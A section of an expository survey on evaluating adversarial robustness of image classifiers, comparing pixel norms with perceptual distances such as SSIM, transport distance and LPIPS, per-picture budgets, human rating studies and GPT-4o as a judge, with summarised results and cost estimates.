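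## Can a better distance, or a human check, take the place of the norm?

ℓp norms measure how far pixel values move and ignore what a picture shows, so an obvious remedy is a distance that takes account of what people see. Tramèr and colleagues proved a limit on this approach. Suppose a distance were aligned with the oracle, so that every picture was nearer to all pictures of its own class than to any other picture. It would then give a perfect digit classifier in three steps.

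1. Store one labelled picture of each digit, ten in all.
2. Measure the distance from a new picture to each of the ten.
3. Return the label of the nearest one.

With an aligned distance, the stored picture of the same class is always nearer than the other nine, so the label of the nearest one is always right. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can set the distance between two pictures to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't, and this distance is aligned. Building an aligned distance is therefore exactly as hard as solving the classification task.

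The proof covers only perfect alignment, but part of it carries over to approximate distances. If the stored picture of the right class is nearest for 98% of new pictures, the resulting classifier is 98% accurate. So a distance that is nearly right across all pictures is about as hard to build as a nearly perfect classifier.

A robustness test needs only a radius around each test picture within which the class stays the same, and it doesn't matter how the distance ranks pictures further away. A pixel norm with a tiny budget already meets this condition. A better distance would meet it while also allowing more harmless changes, such as small shifts, and the proof doesn't rule this out for most pictures. But such a distance could be used to correctly label any picture within the radius of a labelled one. That is part of a classifier's task, so we should expect the distance to make some of a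 classifier's mistakes.

### Structural similarity and transport distance

Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two pictures through small windows. In each window it multiplies three scores for agreement in average brightness, contrast, and the pattern of light and dark. Identical pictures score 1. The brightness score for windows with averages μ and μ′ is 2μμ′/(μ² + μ′²), apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every value in a window rises by 0.1, moving the average from 0.5 to 0.6, the contrast and pattern do not change, and the SSIM is about 0.98. A change of 0.1 is more than three times the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10.

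The score for the whole picture is an average over windows, so it can stay high even when the true class changes. If someone paints a different animal over a small bird, and the score falls to 0 in the 5% of windows this changes, the picture still scores 0.95.

Transport distance, also called Wasserstein or earth mover's distance, treats the brightness in each image as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. Moving a white line of 20 pixels sideways by one pixel takes 20 units of work, and moving it ten pixels takes 200, although both changes have the same ℓ2 size. Transport distance therefore suits shifts and small distortions much better than a norm does, but it can still be smaller for a change of class than for a harmless change. For example, shifting a 3 made of 100 white pixels by three pixels takes 300 units. Turning it into an 8 by moving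 15 pixels' worth of ink ten pixels, from its thicker strokes into its gaps, takes only 150.

### When do people first notice a change?

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested several distances against the point at which people first notice a change. They had surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which used pixel norms. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

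Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to alter it one step at a time, stopping when the change became just noticeable. They could step back to see the original. Each photograph changed in ten ways. Two followed the directions of standard attacks, and the other eight moved a chosen set of pixel values by the same number of brightness steps.

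The eight simple changes allow a test of every pixel norm at once. A change that moves s values by a steps each has an ℓp size of a × s^(1/p), so two changes with the same s and a are equally large for every p. The median participant noticed a change to 288 red values at 62 steps when the values were scattered over the cat photograph, but at 37 steps when they lay around the cat's eyes. If a pixel norm matched what people notice, the two medians would be the same.

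Another result conflicts with all the norms from ℓ1 up to, but not including, ℓ∞. Under these norms, changing more values by the same amount makes a perturbation larger, so people should notice it sooner if the norms match perception. But in the panda picture, people noticed a change to a central square at a median of 6 steps and a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white fur.

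Transport distance, SSIM and distances between a network's internal responses also failed, because pictures with just-noticeable changes lay at very different distances from the original depending on the kind of change. Sen and colleagues tested transport distance by treating each picture as a one-dimensional histogram, so their result is weak evidence about the version that moves brightness across a two-dimensional picture. The test of network responses was unusually harsh, since the responses came from the same network that the two attacks had targeted.

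The ℓ3 norm varied least of all the measures across just-noticeable pictures, though it still varied a good deal. The test used only three photographs, so it is weak support for making ℓ3 the standard norm. The evidence against a perfect match with human perception is stronger, because one clear counterexample is enough. None of this evidence directly concerns whether the true class changes, since a picture of a panda with a just-noticeable square added still shows a panda.

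### Distances taken from a network

LPIPS, which Addepalli and colleagues used in training to keep altered pictures looking like the originals, also compares a network's internal responses. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) replaces the norm with a version of LPIPS for both attack and training.

1. Run both pictures through an image classifier and record the responses at each layer.
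2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of responses to length 1.
3. Divide by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join everything into one long list φ(x), and take the ℓ2 distance between the two lists.

The original LPIPS also weights the responses using human judgements of similarity. Laidlaw and colleagues left the weights out, so their values are not directly comparable with the original's.

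To check how well LPIPS distance matches what people see, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original photograph and an altered one for a second each, with a short blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. LPIPS computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers, far higher than that of ℓ2 distance. Because this correlation is between averages for each attack and strength, it shows that LPIPS can rank kinds of attack by how visible they are, but not that one threshold is safe for every picture. They accept that the threshold may depend on the picture.

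They then trained models against the worst change within an LPIPS bound. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. "All four" counts a picture as correct only if the model resists the ℓ∞, ℓ2, spatial and recolouring attacks. The last column gives accuracy under an attack limited only by LPIPS.

| Trained against | Unaltered | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
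| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| The worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| LPIPS from the model itself | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| LPIPS from AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Training with AlexNet's LPIPS gave the best result against all four attacks together, although the training included none of them. On ImageNet-100, LPIPS training reached 32.5% accuracy against five attacks, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training. The best argument for a learned distance is that it covers many kinds of change with a single bound. On CIFAR-10, however, LPIPS training lost about 20 points of ℓ∞ robustness and, for the AlexNet version, 15 points of ordinary accuracy.

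All these scores use the original label. People in the study judged whether two pictures looked the same, but they did not label the altered pictures. When the LPIPS attack leaves a model with 2% accuracy, most of the failures may well be real mistakes, but confirming this would require labels for the altered pictures.

Computing the LPIPS distance with the model being trained adds a further risk. If the model hardly responds to some stroke or marking, changing that feature produces a small distance, so the bound allows the change and training requires the label to stay the same. The model could then continue to ignore a feature it should use.

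Addepalli and colleagues found that a distance that predicts what people notice can fail to predict what changes the class. They expected some attacks to keep the class and others to change it. LPIPS computed with AlexNet, which did best in Laidlaw and colleagues' study, failed to separate the two groups, but LPIPS computed with an adversarially trained network separated them well. That fits Tramèr and colleagues' proof, since the distance improved when it used a network that better approximated the oracle. But Addepalli and colleagues sorted the attacks by how they had made them, not by asking people, so the finding depends partly on their assumptions about robust networks.

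### What does a small LPIPS distance mean?

Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured their 8/255 attacks on vision-language models with both LPIPS and SSIM, and compared them with two harmless operations.

| Change | Mean LPIPS (lower is more similar) | Mean SSIM (higher is more similar) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack at ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |
| Light JPEG compression | 0.006 | 0.967 |

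By LPIPS, the attack is about as large as the crop and eleven times as large as the compression. By SSIM, the crop is by far the largest change of the three. It also scores far worse than the repainted bird's 0.95, though a two-pixel crop almost never changes what a photograph shows. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call their changes small but not strictly imperceptible, which seems fair. Individual pictures vary widely around the averages, and some attacked at 8/255 had an LPIPS distance above 0.3.

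*Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) gives an example in which LPIPS seems too lenient. Halving the brightness of a picture visibly spoiled it but produced a distance of only 0.127. That is a flaw in a measure of picture quality. But dimming a picture of a dog doesn't change its true class, so for the purpose of preserving the class, the distance is arguably too large. A threshold of 0.1 would exclude the dimmed picture but allow the average attack at 8/255.

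A distance computed by a network also inherits the network's adversarial examples. *E-LPIPS* (2019) started from a slightly noisy copy of a picture and found other pictures at the same LPIPS distance from the original but 15 to 16 times as far from it in ℓ2 as the noisy copy. An attacker limited only by LPIPS distance can therefore make large changes that barely increase it. The paper's own distance, which averages over random transformations of the pictures, reduced the factor to 3.

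The opposite error, a large LPIPS distance between pictures that look alike, is just as easy to produce. In another search, *E-LPIPS* kept pictures within a small ℓ2 ball around the original, where they still looked very similar to it, and raised their LPIPS distance from it to between 1.7 and 3.1 times the average distance between different pictures in the dataset. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows an attack on AlexNet-based LPIPS that uses invisible changes. *R-LPIPS* (2023) reports similar failures and offers a more robust version, which gave the same changes small distances.

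### A separate budget for each picture

Another remedy keeps the norm but lets ε vary from input to input. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proposed this in 2021, as did Chowdhury and Urner in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*. Ideally, the ε for each image would be slightly smaller than ε*(x), the distance at which the true class changes, but nobody knows ε*(x) for real images.

Setting each picture's budget at half the distance to the nearest picture with a different label would make the budgets far too large. The rule would keep the balls of differently labelled pictures from overlapping, and no person would have to label anything new. But on CIFAR-10, half of the mean ℓ∞ distance that Yang and colleagues measured is 0.24, or 61 brightness steps, while Sharif and colleagues could mislead most people at a budget of 0.1. The nearest labelled picture of another class is usually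 much further away than the nearest possible picture of that kind, so the rule works only where labelled pictures lie close together near the border between classes.

Features of the picture itself, such as the contrast that Addepalli and colleagues examined, might be a better guide than the norm. To set a perturbation budget based on contrast, researchers would need people to label altered pictures at many levels of contrast.

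Even a perfect budget for each picture would leave the norm ball the wrong shape. Sen and colleagues' hypothesis allowed each photograph its own threshold, and the norms still failed, because people noticed some changes to the same photograph much sooner than other changes of equal size. The mismatch between the norm and the true class would also remain. Per-picture budgets can therefore remove wrong labels from a test, but they do little to widen the range of changes it covers.

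### Asking people instead of measuring

If a person is the final judge, the test needs neither a distance nor an original picture. In 2018, Tom Brown, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed such a contest, called Unrestricted Adversarial Examples. Defenders would submit classifiers that told birds from bicycles, and attackers could submit any picture that was unmistakably one or the other. An attacker would win by finding a picture that the classifier confidently got wrong. Using only clear pictures of two very different things avoids most disputes about the true class, but it also means the contest provides little evidence about classes that shade into each other.

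Later attacks of this kind usually recolour an existing photograph or redraw it with an image generator, and their designers often claim that people can't see the changes. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing such claims, sets three conditions for a successful attack: most people, serving as the oracle, give the altered picture the same label as the original; the model gives it a different label; and people rate altered pictures as about as real as unaltered ones.

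Their studies measure the third. Participants first pass a test for colour blindness and show that they can spot obvious edits. Each then rates 50 real pictures and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six attention checks are mixed in.

A study that finds no significant difference between real and altered pictures may have had too few participants, so Fazlija and colleagues require positive evidence that the average ratings differ by less than 0.2. They used simulations based on their first three studies to choose that margin and a sample of 50 people per attack.

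All six attacks tested failed. Three changed colours and three used image generators. All six targeted an ImageNet model adversarially trained at 4/255. The table shows the attacks with the smallest and largest gaps in average rating.

| Attack | Method | Fooled the model | Altered pictures | Real pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Image generator | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| NCF | Recolouring | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

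Even the smaller gap is more than five times the allowed margin. The attack that fooled the model most often was also the easiest for people to spot, though Fazlija and colleagues found no general correlation between the two.

They also checked whether automatic measures could replace the raters. A score combining eight measures ranked NCF first and almost reversed the human ranking. Of 15 measures that compare an altered picture with its original, the best rarely had a correlation with human ratings above 0.3, and for three of the attacks its correlation was close to zero. These correlations are much lower than the 0.94 for LPIPS, partly because they were calculated across individual pictures rather than averages for whole attacks.

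Nobody in these studies named what a picture showed. This matters most for the ACA attack, which Fazlija and colleagues describe as producing new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals. Some of these pictures may no longer show the original class, in which case the model's changed answer could be right. Adding a question about the class to the framework could settle this.

### What would human labels cost?

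Fazlija and colleagues estimate that a study with 50 participants costs about £215. It produces 2,500 ratings of altered pictures. They ran six studies, some of them larger, and invited 599 people in total. The 346 people who gave usable answers provided 17,300 ratings of altered pictures and 17,300 of real ones.

If naming a class takes as long as rating a picture, getting five labels for each of 10,000 attacked test pictures would take 50,000 judgements and cost about £4,300 for one attack on one model. That is affordable for an important result. At the same rate, labelling every candidate in a search that produces 1,000,000 pictures would cost about £430,000, so people can check an attack's final pictures, but using them to guide the search would be too expensive.

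### Can a model be the judge?

A vision-language model can answer in seconds. Fazlija and colleagues gave the same rating task to one such model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Using it to judge one altered version of each of their 2,966 photographs would cost about $4.90.

GPT-4o correctly labelled 96% of the real pictures and detected between 89% and 95% of the altered ones for four of the six attacks. It detected 61% for ACA and only 29% for AdvPP. People also found these two attacks among the hardest to spot, but on average they still rated AdvPP's pictures as modified, while GPT-4o rated them as real. Fazlija and colleagues recommend the model as a first screen, which seems right because it saves money by catching the obvious failures and leaves the rest for people to check.

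None of these attacks targeted GPT-4o, so its errors show how a judge performs when nobody is trying to fool it. GPT-4 was also less accurate than people on pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues had altered to fool a different network. Newer models are stronger but still vulnerable to attack, as Zhao and colleagues showed for commercial models.

The good agreement between judge models and people in some studies can also mislead. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' judge almost always agreed with people, but it received the benchmark's correct answer along with the picture and only had to decide whether a reply matched that answer. A judge of adversarial pictures has no such answer, because the correct answer for x + δ is unknown.

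A more serious problem arises when the judge becomes part of the search. Call the judge J and suppose that an attack succeeds whenever f(x + δ) differs from J(x + δ). The search then looks for any disagreement, including pictures on which f is right and J is wrong. It doesn't help much if J errs on only one picture in a thousand, because a search can look through thousands of pictures in each ball. The relevant error rate is the share of balls that contain any picture J gets wrong. This is J's own failure rate under the oracle definition of robustness, and measuring it requires the oracle that J was meant to replace.

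Hiding the judge from the attacker helps for a while. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested a separate model that checked another model's answers, and found that it resisted attacks only until the attacker could query it or compute its gradients. A benchmark could keep its judge private, but then other researchers couldn't reproduce the scores. Hiding the judge also doesn't correct mistakes that it shares with the model under test. If both still classify a picture as a "3" after the attacker has changed its strokes to make an 8, the test records a correct answer.
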